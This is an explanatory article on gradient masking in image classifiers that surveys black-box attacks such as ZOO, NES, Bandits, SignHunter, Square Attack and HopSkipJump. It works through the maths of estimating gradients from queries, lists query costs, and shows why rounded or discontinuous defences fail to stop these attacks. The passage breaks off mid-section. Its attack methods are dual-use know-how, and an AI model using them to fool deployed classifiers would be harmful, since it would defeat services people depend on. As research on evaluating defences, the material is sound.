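# Gradient masking by defensive preprocessing, and whether discontinuous transformations block black-box gradient estimation

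## Adversarial examples, defensive transformations and masked gradients

Gradient masking is a property of some machine-learning models, most often image classifiers. Small changes to an input can still produce a wrong answer, but an attacker gets no useful indication from the model of which changes will do so. The property can arise by accident during training, or because a designer added a transformation to stop attacks, such as a filter that rounds pixels before classification or a function that alters confidence scores before the service returns them. Researchers named the effect in 2016 and have since broken many defences that depend on it, but designers continue to propose new ones.

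### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier scores each class on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score. Most neural networks compute raw scores, called logits, and convert them into probabilities that add up to one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but the paper's network labels the altered one a yield sign.

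The fixed limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. Under the ℓ∞ measure, ε caps the change to each pixel value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) mostly allowed 0.031 on small colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 measure, ε caps the total length of the change, so an attacker may concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

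To track progress towards an error, attackers commonly use the margin loss. Write f(x, j) for the score of class j on image x, and y for the class that the network currently assigns. Then

L(x) = f(x, y) − max f(x, j), with the maximum over every class j other than y.

If a network gives "airplane" a logit of 5.1 and the runner-up, "ship", a logit of 3.4, the margin is 1.7. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compute the margin from logits because logits change more linearly with the image than probabilities do. An attacker who receives only probabilities can still compute the margin, since the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

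The gradient of the margin, ∇L(x), is a list with one slope per pixel value. Each slope gives the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the change that lowers this approximation most is δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x)), which moves every value by the full ε, down where the slope is positive and up where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it in a version that raises the training loss. The margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. If every slope in the airplane image has size 0.02, the drop is 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.02, or about 1.9, enough to turn a margin of 1.7 into −0.2. An attacker who picks the signs at random would typically shift the margin by only about 0.03, because the contributions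 cancel. The attack therefore depends almost entirely on knowing the signs, so a defender who can hide them appears to gain a lot.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the near-linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the method's images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks use projected gradient descent, which repeats the calculation in small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed distance from the original.

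### What an attacker knows and sees

Computing ∇L(x) directly requires the network's internal parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these parameters and full knowledge of any defence. This assumption favours the attacker. Its main purpose is to test a system against the worst case (NIST, 2025). In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

Black-box attacks depend on how much the model returns for each query. A score-based attack uses the scores, from which the attacker can calculate the margin and track how it changes. A label-only attack, also called decision-based, uses only the predicted class. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box methods, the score-based attacker starts from the original image and lowers the margin while staying within the budget. The label-only attacker starts from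 an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original, keeping each move only if the image is still misclassified.

A transfer attack does not use the target's gradient. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model, the substitute, with ordinary white-box methods and submits them to the target. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitutes on labels that the target returned. After 800 queries to each target, examples from the best substitutes fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. These results show that an attacker can succeed without the target's scores or gradients, but they are weak evidence about small changes to photographs, because the models classified handwritten digits and the allowed perturbation was large, 0.3 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale.

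### Where a defence can act

A designer can place a transformation in front of the network, within it, or after it.

A defensive transformation placed before the network is a preprocessor. Athalye and colleagues write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where f is the original network and g returns an image close to its input, as a denoising filter does. Inside the network, the designer changes the activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, for example by rounding them. After the network, a score transformation changes the scores before the attacker receives them. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distinguishes preprocessing from score transformation by the order in which the transformation D and the margin function L are applied. The attacker observes L(D(x)), the true margin of an altered image, with preprocessing, and D(L(x)), an altered report of the true margin,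 with a score transformation.

Because a preprocessor acts before the classifier, it can change the label of a clean image, which may reduce accuracy. It can also remove some adversarial examples or create new ones. The score transformations that Fu and colleagues study never change the winning class, so they do not change accuracy or the set of adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that, against label-only attacks, their defence "neither helps nor harms".

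### Continuous and discontinuous functions

A transformation's shape determines whether it hides the slope. Four terms describe the relevant shapes, and functions of a single number t are enough to illustrate them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | No jumps: a small enough change in t always gives a small change in the output | The absolute value of t, which has a corner at 0 |
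| Differentiable | A definite slope at every point | t² |
| Piecewise constant | Flat stretches with jumps between them | t rounded to the nearest tenth |
| Piecewise continuous | Continuous stretches with jumps between them | t minus its whole-number part, which climbs from 0 towards 1 and drops back to 0 at each whole number |

Every differentiable function is continuous, but some continuous functions, such as the absolute value, are not differentiable everywhere. Many undefended networks are also continuous, with a usable slope everywhere except at scattered corners. "Smooth" usually means differentiable with a continuous slope, so "non-smooth" can describe a function with either a corner or a jump, which pose very different difficulties for an attacker.

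Rounding is the usual example of a function with no useful derivative. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that in networks that round their internal numbers heavily, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradients appear to vanish. The sawtooth in the last row of the table instead has a derivative of 1 at nearly every point. This suggests that the output grows with t, yet it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as t goes from 0.9 to 1.1. An attacker needs to know how the output changes over a finite distance, which a derivative can't show because it describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood.

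### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues coined the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient to follow because it copies the label of the most similar stored image. They objected that such defences hide the directions in which the model is sensitive without removing them, and that an attacker can find them by other means.

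*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) illustrates gradient masking with a thought experiment. If a model returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", tiny changes to the image move those figures, which reveals which changes make "cat" more likely. If the same model returns only "airplane", tiny changes have no visible effect and the output no longer provides a gradient, but the model still classifies as cats all the images it did before.

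Defensive distillation, which trains one network on the probabilities that another network produced, showed the same pattern in practice. Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it on the distilled network itself, but succeeded at every setting of the defence they tried when they computed it on a substitute. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training images, and that a substitute trained in the ordinary way still has them.

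Masking can also arise unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. These examples came from one-step attacks, which need little computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a one-step white-box attack raised the error rate of one such network to 26.8%, whereas examples transferred from an unrelated network raised it to 36.5%, even though the transfer attack used less information about the target. Sharp curvature near each image had made the gradient there a poor guide to which changes would cause errors. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step first and computed the gradient from there, the error rate rose to 64.3%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a simpler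 cause in classifiers for voting ballots, where some trained models were so confident that the limited precision of computer arithmetic turned their gradients into exact zeros.

Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for masking that is inherent in a defence's design, and they distinguish three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic is unstable. The attack on these defences, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the defence unchanged but computes gradients through a smooth substitute. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at each query, so a single gradient calculation reflects only one random draw. Averaging over many draws, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), recovers the underlying gradient. Vanishing and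 exploding gradients appear when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes the overall gradient a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than 10⁻¹⁵, while fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million.

The survey behind this classification covered nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers all claimed white-box security without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

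### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A paper that presents a defence may show that the derivative does not exist or is zero, that an attacker cannot estimate the gradient from queries, or that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. Only the third is robustness, and neither of the first two implies it.

For the airplane image, let t be the fraction of the budget that the attacker has used in the best direction, and let the true margin be 1.7 − 1.9t. Suppose the service rounds the margin to the nearest half before returning it. The derivative of the reported value is then zero almost everywhere. But a query at t = 0 returns 1.5 and a query at t = 0.4 returns 1.0, so the attacker measures a slope of −1.25. The true slope is −1.9, but the estimate has the correct sign, which is what the attack needs. Uesato and colleagues draw the same contrast in general terms between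 exact gradients, which depend on an infinitesimally small region, and query methods, which measure the effect of finite changes.

If the service returns only the label, every query along this line up to 89% of the budget returns "airplane", and nearby queries reveal no slope. At 95% of the budget, the true margin is about −0.1 and the image is misclassified, as before. A robust network would have a different margin, say 1.7 − 1.2t in its worst direction, which is still 0.5 at the full budget (t = 1). Revealing that network's gradient would not help an attacker cause a misclassification within the budget.

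Some real models are of this last sort, though they are only partly robust. Athalye and colleagues attacked a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on strong adversarial examples. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and Athalye and colleagues believe that its gradients are not obfuscated.

Uesato and colleagues measure the gap between apparent and real security as "obscurity", the average loss under the worst possible change within the budget minus the average loss under the attack the evaluator ran. Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack raises the lower bound on it. Obscurity is a matter of degree, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking the same way. A defence that only makes gradients hard to measure may still be worth having if its attackers depend on scores and can make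 few queries. Its security then depends on those limits, which an attacker can avoid by using labels or a substitute model instead.

Fu and colleagues argue that a smooth transformation of the scores must reveal a reliable direction to anyone who queries it, but a non-smooth one need not. They based the Dashed Line Defense, a score transformation with deliberate jumps, on this argument. The question is whether this difference holds for scores, preprocessors and internal layers, or whether an attacker can also measure a direction across the jumps by making queries a finite distance apart.

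## How an attacker estimates a gradient from queries

A score-based attacker can estimate the slope of the margin L along the line between two slightly different images by comparing their margins. Attacks differ in which directions they test and how much information they require before updating the image.

### One pixel value at a time

The most direct method raises a single pixel value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two margins. With eᵢ standing for a change of 1 in pixel value i and no change elsewhere,

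slope of value i ≈ [L(x + μeᵢ) − L(x − μeᵢ)] / 2μ.

The distance μ is the probe radius. On a smooth loss, reducing μ shrinks the error of this ratio in proportion to μ², but it also shrinks the difference between the two margins. If μ is too small, rounding error or noise in the scores exceeds that difference.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this formula with μ = 0.0001 to attack deep networks. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. The attack uses the logarithms of the returned probabilities because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which then dominates the raw values.

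The method is accurate but needs two queries per pixel value, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299-by-299 colour images, one full gradient needs 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single step takes about three hours.

Chen and colleagues therefore never computed a full gradient. In each round they picked 128 pixel values at random, estimated the slope for each and updated them. For large images they also searched for a coarse 32-by-32 pattern of changes and enlarged it to full size, which cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. With a limit of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of images, though its changes had about three times the ℓ2 length of a white-box attack's. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.20 against 0.18 for the white-box attack.

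Those attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as success. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class. Chen and colleagues got the network to classify an image of a bagel as a "grand piano", a class it had initially given a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

An attacker can instead change every pixel value at once. Let u be a direction made of d random numbers, one per pixel value, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker draws m such directions and computes

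estimate = (1/m) Σ [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)] uᵢ / μ.

Each term is the measured slope along one direction, multiplied by that direction. Directions in which the margin changes steeply therefore count for more.

In a two-pixel example, the true gradient is (3, 1) and, for simplicity, each direction has entries of 1 or −1. The slope along (1, −1) is 2, which contributes (2, −2), and the slope along (1, 1) is 4, which contributes (4, 4). Their average is the exact gradient. The first direction alone would have given the second pixel the wrong sign, but a step against (2, −2) would still have lowered the margin, because 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) is positive. When the loss is linear, the dot product of the true gradient and the estimate is an average of squares for any set of directions, so it can't be negative. A step against a bad estimate may therefore make slow progress, but it cannot raise the margin.

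In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers under the name Natural Evolution Strategies (NES). They queried in pairs, at x + μu and x − μu, which takes two queries per direction but cancels the part of the error caused by the loss's curvature.

The derivation of NES also identifies what the attacker is measuring. The aim is to lower the average of L over a cloud of random points around x, which is the smoothed loss L_μ. Its gradient is

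∇L_μ(x) = E[L(x + μu) u] / μ,

where E is the average over all random directions. To obtain this formula one differentiates the bell curve that weights the points and leaves L alone, so L itself does not need a derivative. The estimate agrees with the slope of L only where L is nearly straight over the distance μ, a condition that fails when the loss has jumps.

Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation (SPSA) uses paired queries and directions whose entries are each 1 or −1. Uesato and colleagues turned this older method into an attack and compared it with NES and ZOO on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a network with 75% accuracy. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 2 out of 255 levels and take at most 300 steps. The table gives the network's accuracy after each attack.

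| Slopes measured per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES are practically the same attack. ZOO performs much worse, although Uesato and colleagues ran it without the coarse patterns and the prioritization of important pixels that its designers used on ImageNet. The query budgets were also generous, with even the first row allowing about 150,000 queries per image, since estimating each slope takes two.

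### What an estimate costs

How good is an estimate from m random directions? For a linear loss with gradient g the answer is a short calculation. The estimate equals g on average. A single direction contributes a vector whose expected squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖², far longer than g itself, and nearly all of the excess is noise that points away from g. Averaging m independent contributions divides the noise by m, which leaves an expected squared length of

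‖g‖² × [1 + (d + 1)/m].

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/m).

A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, 100 directions give a cosine of 0.18 and 3,072 directions give 0.71. For Inception-v3, the same numbers of directions give cosines of only 0.02 and 0.11.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is the fraction of the best step's drop in the margin that the attacker gets from a step of the same length. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the drop depends on how many signs the estimate gets right. For the airplane image described earlier, an estimate from 100 random directions gets about 57% of the signs right. A full step along those signs lowers the margin by about 0.27, compared with 1.9 for the best step and 0.03 for random signs.

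An attacker who instead measures 100 individual pixel values knows those slopes exactly and nothing about the other 2,972. Moving the 100 values lowers the margin by only 0.06. This partly explains ZOO's poor results in the comparison, which used an ℓ∞ budget. Under that budget, slightly reliable information about every pixel value, which random directions provide, helps more than exact information about a few. With enough queries to measure every pixel value, the one-at-a-time method does better because it finds the sign of every slope.

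### Why a poor estimate is enough

A single step along an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.18 is nearly useless. Over many steps, the errors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the correct component adds up. If the loss is linear and the attacker sums the raw estimates, 31 steps with 100 directions each amount to one estimate with 3,100 directions, and the total movement has a cosine of 0.71. Splitting the queries this way loses almost no accuracy. On a real network, whose gradient changes from place to place, it also lets the attacker measure again at each new point and stop as soon as the label changes.

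The NES experiments on Inception-v3 show that an attack can succeed with very inaccurate gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, two for each of 25 directions, which by the formula gives a cosine of about 0.01. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, the attack reached a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. Even if the gradient had stayed the same throughout, all those queries together would have given a cosine of only about 0.15.

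Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurate a gradient estimate needs to be. They computed the true gradient for ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values, and set the remaining signs at random. A single step using the full perturbation budget of 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. A large photograph has so many pixel values that the best possible step usually lowers the margin much further than the attacker needs, so a fraction of that reduction is enough. A defense therefore has to make the estimate so inaccurate that the attacker can't use its remaining correlation with the true gradient to fool the classifier within the query limit.

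### Savings from prior knowledge

When an attacker takes fewer measurements than the image has pixel values, many different gradients fit those measurements. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES comes close to the least-squares solution, which is the shortest gradient consistent with the measurements, and that this solution is optimal for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient. Better averaging therefore can't save many queries, but prior knowledge about the gradient can. The paper identifies two kinds of prior knowledge that an attacker has.

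First, the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Successive gradients in an NES attack typically had a cosine of about 0.9, so discarding the old estimate at each step wastes most of the queries used to make it. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so an attacker can assume one slope for each small square tile and estimate far fewer numbers. With tiles 6 pixels wide, an Inception-v3 image has about 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203. By the formula above, 100 directions would then give a cosine of 0.11 instead of 0.02. The actual cosine would be somewhat lower because slopes within a tile are not exactly equal.

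The Bandits attack is named after bandit problems, in which a player chooses an action each round and sees only the result of that action. The attacker keeps a guess v of the gradient from round to round and updates it using only two queries per round. To do this, the attacker tilts v slightly towards a random direction and slightly away from it, takes a small trial step along each tilted version, and compares the two margins. The attacker then moves v towards the version along which the margin rose more, and moves the image one step against the updated v.

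The table gives their results for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Failed | Average queries when successful | Average on images that NES also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, slow change only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, slow change and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Average query counts can be misleading, as the second row shows, because they include only the images on which an attack succeeded. Bandits with one kind of prior knowledge has a higher average than NES only because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images that both attacks could handle, it needed 30% fewer queries. Conversely, an attack that fails on everything except the easiest images may have a very low average.

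### Signs without sizes

A full step under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each slope, so the attacker doesn't need to measure its size. SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), searches for the signs directly. It starts with one sign for every pixel value, flips the signs in one block at a time, and keeps each flip if the margin falls. The blocks shrink from the entire image to halves, quarters and eventually single values.

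Suppose the margin has slopes of 3, −1, −2 and −4 with respect to four pixel values, and the attacker starts by raising all four by one unit. This changes the margin by −4. Flipping all four signs would make the change +4, so the attacker rejects that flip. Flipping the first two makes it −8, so the attacker keeps that flip. Flipping the last two as well would make it +4, so the attacker rejects that. The attacker then tries single values. Flipping the first back would make the change −2, but flipping the second back makes it −10, which is the best possible result. At each step the attacker only compares two margins to see which is lower, and doesn't need to know the slopes.

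SignHunter makes each test at the full budget ε, so every query is also a candidate adversarial example, and the differences SignHunter compares are large. ZOO changes a pixel value by only 0.0001 in each probe, about a fortieth of one level in an ordinary image file.

On one task with 1,000 images, the SignHunter attack never failed and needed 11 queries on average. ZOSignSGD, which estimates a gradient from random directions and then takes its sign, failed on 63% of the images and averaged 157 queries on the rest. On two other tasks, SignHunter failed on 7% and 2% of images and averaged 121 and 579 queries.

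### Random search

Random search lowers the margin without estimating the gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the image, queries the result, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Fu and colleagues use this loop as their general model of a score-based attack.

The random search loop depends only on the sign of the difference between two margins. If a service reported the square root of each positive margin, or ten times its value, an attacker using random search would make the same decisions until the attack succeeded, while one using NES would get a gradient estimate of a different length. A defence can therefore mislead random search only by changing the order of the margins or by making different margins look equal.

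The method is efficient because of how it chooses proposals. Square Attack changes one square patch of the image at a time, pushing its pixel values to the edge of the budget, and uses smaller patches as the attack proceeds. Squares suit images, as tiles do, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. In an 8-by-8 patch in one colour channel, with slopes of size 0.02 and a budget of 0.031, switching the patch from one edge of the budget to the other changes the margin by 0.08 if all 64 slopes have the same sign, but typically by only 0.01 if their signs are random.

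### What undefended models withstand

In recent measurements, attackers needed a few hundred queries to fool an undefended network. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an undefended ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, using at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Budget | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
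|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.38% | 112 |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 98.97% | 230 |
| Bandits | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 98.03% | 186 |
| Square Attack | ℓ2, 1.0 | 87.76% | 466 |
| Bandits | ℓ2, 1.0 | 82.68% | 546 |

The ℓ2 attacks are harder partly because the budget is smaller. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, nearly three times the limit in the last two rows. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 is larger than the 0.031 that many CIFAR-10 studies use, which raises the success rates reported here.

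Attacking larger images did not take many more queries. On ImageNet photographs and a larger network, ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded 99.47% of the time with an average of 134 queries. The steep rise in queries with image size that the cosine formula predicts applies to an attacker with no prior knowledge, whereas a search with square patches has a good deal of such knowledge built in. The type of network made more difference. Bandits fooled ResNet-50 on 87.05% of images and ViT-B/16, a transformer, on 76.46%. Zheng and colleagues also found ViT-B/16 more resistant than ResNet-50, and they attribute this to smoother decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate the images a network puts in one class from those it puts in another.

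The BlackboxBench ranking by Zheng and colleagues covers attacks published up to 2023. Square Attack ranked highest among random-search methods, and SignHunter ranked highest among gradient-estimation methods. MCG, which combines queries with substitute models that the attacker can inspect, ranked first among all score-based attacks. PRGF, which also combines the two, came close. A substitute's gradient is another form of prior knowledge, and it reduces the number of directions the attacker has to test on the target. Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries whatever the method, so a test set of images near the boundary makes any attack look more efficient.

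In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues' paper on NES, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, a Square Attack of 112 queries costs about 27 cents, and a median targeted NES attack, at 11,550 queries, costs about $28. A defender trying to make attacks unaffordable could raise the cost of Square Attack tenfold, and it would still be under $3 an image.

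### Attacks that see only labels

Hiding the scores removes the margin, but an attacker can partly replace it. In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues found that when the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624 and the success rate fell to 93.6%. This attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original, keeping the target as the top class. A version of it made Google's commercial Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

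When the attacker saw only labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score. They made 50 copies of the current image, each with a small random change, and counted how many the classifier labeled as the target class. An image deep inside the target class keeps that label under nearly every change, while one near the boundary keeps it under only some, so the count changes gradually even though the label changes abruptly. They then used NES to estimate the gradient of this count. Each estimate used 50 points with 50 label queries per point, or 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries, which would have cost about $6,500 at Clarifai's rate.

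The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, uses no substitute score. From the misclassified starting image, the attacker alternates random steps along the decision boundary with small steps towards the original image, and undoes any step that restores the correct label. This is a random search that reduces the distance to the original image instead of the margin. Progress is slow because the attacker learns from most queries only whether one random step was acceptable.

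HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright introduced in 2019, estimates a gradient direction from the model's labels. It first uses bisection to find the decision boundary between a misclassified image and the original. The attacker queries the image halfway between the two, keeps the half of the line that contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.

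At the boundary point b, the attacker sends m probes in random directions. Let φ be 1 if the network misclassifies a probe and −1 if it gives the original label, and let φ̄ be the average of the m answers. Up to its overall length, the estimate is

(1/m) Σ [φ(b + μuᵢ) − φ̄] uᵢ.

The estimate adds the directions of the misclassified probes and subtracts those of the others, so it points across the boundary into the region of errors. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when the bisection has stopped slightly to one side of the boundary and most answers agree. The attacker takes a step in the estimated direction, bisects back towards the original image, and normally ends up closer to it. The probe radius has to be larger than the error left by the bisection, or all the probes will return the same label.

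Each answer is a single bit, yet surprisingly little is lost. If the boundary is flat and b lies exactly on it, the cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about

1 / √(1 + πd/2m).

With 100 probes on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.14 for an attacker who sees only labels, compared with 0.18 for one who sees exact margins. The attacker needs about 157 labels to match the accuracy of 100 margins. The label's derivative is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it does not exist, so all the information in the labels comes from the jump at that boundary.

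Label-only attacks need many queries, mainly because the attacker starts from a distant image and has to find the boundary again in every round. By default, HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number, for a total of about 2,250 probes after ten rounds, excluding bisection queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the number of queries generally needed at dozens for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

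Substitute models also narrow that gap. CISA, a label-only attack, uses one to estimate the target's gradient and corrects the estimate with the labels the target returns. Among the label-only attacks that Zheng and colleagues ranked in BlackboxBench, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries for both targeted and untargeted attacks, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

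## What a jump in the loss does to the estimate

A service that rounds the margin returns a step function, which has no useful derivative. An attacker can often still estimate its overall slope by querying random points, because the estimate follows the smoothed loss L_μ, which is an average over many such probes. Whether jumps block the attack depends on their size and direction relative to the distance the probes cover.

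### Why the smoothed loss always has a slope

The smoothed loss L_μ(x) averages L over the random points x + μu. Write φ for the bell-curve density of u, which sets the weight of each point. Substituting z = x + μu gives

L_μ(x) = μ⁻ᵈ ∫ L(z) φ((z − x)/μ) dz.

The image x now appears only inside φ. Moving x slides a smooth set of weights over fixed values of L, so the average changes smoothly even where L jumps. Differentiating the weights gives

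∇L_μ(x) = μ⁻ᵈ ∫ L(z) · (z − x)/μ² · φ((z − x)/μ) dz = E[L(x + μu) u] / μ.

This is the NES formula from the previous section. It holds for any bounded measurable loss, which includes any bounded loss a computer can evaluate. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives the same proof for functions that need not be differentiable. Subtracting L(x) from each answer, as the estimate in the previous section does, leaves the average unchanged because u averages zero.

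The measured slope also has a ceiling. Along a direction v of length 1, it equals E[L(x + μu)(v · u)]/μ. The number v · u follows a single bell curve, and its average size is √(2/π), about 0.80. If L never exceeds B in size, then

|slope of L_μ along v| ≤ √(2/π) · B/μ.

For a loss between −1 and 1 and a probe radius of 0.1, the slope is therefore at most 8, no matter how many jumps the loss has. A single jump from −B to B exactly at x reaches the upper bound.

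### A staircase

If a loss function of one variable jumps up by w at every multiple of w and is flat in between, its average slope is 1. But its derivative is 0 except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

The measured slope of the smoothed loss is the sum of the contributions from each edge. A jump of height w at distance a contributes w/μ times the standard normal density at a/μ. That density is 0.399 at the edge, 0.054 at two probe radii and 0.0000015 at five.

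| Probe radius μ | Measured slope in mid-step | Measured slope at an edge |
|---|---|---|
| w/10 | 0.00003 | 3.99 |
| w/4 | 0.43 | 1.60 |
| w/2 | 0.986 | 1.014 |

With a probe radius of w/10, where w is the step width, a probe from the middle of a step must travel five radii to reach an edge. Only about one in 1.7 million does, so the attacker almost always sees the same answer and learns nothing. With a radius of w/2, the measured slope is within 1.5% of the average slope everywhere, and with a radius of w the error falls to about five parts in a billion. If the staircase follows the trend, every jump contributes to the estimate with the same sign as the trend, so the estimate never has the wrong sign on average.

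For an image, the relevant distance is how far the probes move the margin. In the airplane example, 3,072 slopes of size 0.02 give a gradient of length 1.11, so random probes with a radius of 0.031 per pixel value move the margin by about 0.034. If the service rounds the margin to the nearest 0.05, the probes move it by more than half a rounding step, and the measured slope is accurate to 0.02%.

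Rounding to the nearest half has a different effect because the probes cover only a fifteenth of a step. At a true margin of 1.5, in the middle of a step, they detect no change. But the image starts at 1.7, close enough to the edge at 1.75 that about one probe in 14 returns 2.0 instead of 1.5. The measured slope is about twice the true one, but in the right direction. An attacker who keeps that direction can follow it across the flat stretch, much as the Bandits attack keeps its guess from round to round.

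The effect of rounding also depends on the attack. One of ZOO's probes moves the airplane's margin by two millionths, so rounding to three decimals would make ZOO's gradient estimate zero except near a jump. The same rounding would hardly affect an attack that probes at the full budget.

### Dither

Engineers use the same effect deliberately when they convert sound or images to a limited number of levels. On its own, the value 0.3 always rounds to 0. If the engineer first adds random noise, called dither, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum rounds to 1 in 30% of cases and to 0 in the rest, so the average is exactly 0.3. Uniform noise one full step wide makes the average exact for any value, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step comes very close.

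In a query attack, the attacker's random probes act as dither for the defender's rounding. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the rounding error at a given image is always the same, but errors at different images differ and can cancel. *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky, Pavlov and colleagues, 2023) studies errors that are fixed at each point in this way.

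Dither requires more queries than exact margins would, because rounding adds noise to every answer. When the probes typically move the margin by half a step, an attacker needs about a third more of them for the same accuracy. If the margin starts in the middle of a step, probes that move it by a quarter of a step require 3.9 times as many queries as exact margins, and those that move it by a tenth require about 65,000 times as many. If it starts right at an edge, even very short probes require only π/2, or about 1.57, times as many. The same factor applies to a label-only attacker at the decision boundary, because the predicted label has a single jump there.

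### Exact gradients miss the jumps

When the loss has jumps, an attacker who knows the full model and averages its exact gradients at many random points can fail where an attacker who estimates the gradient from queries succeeds.

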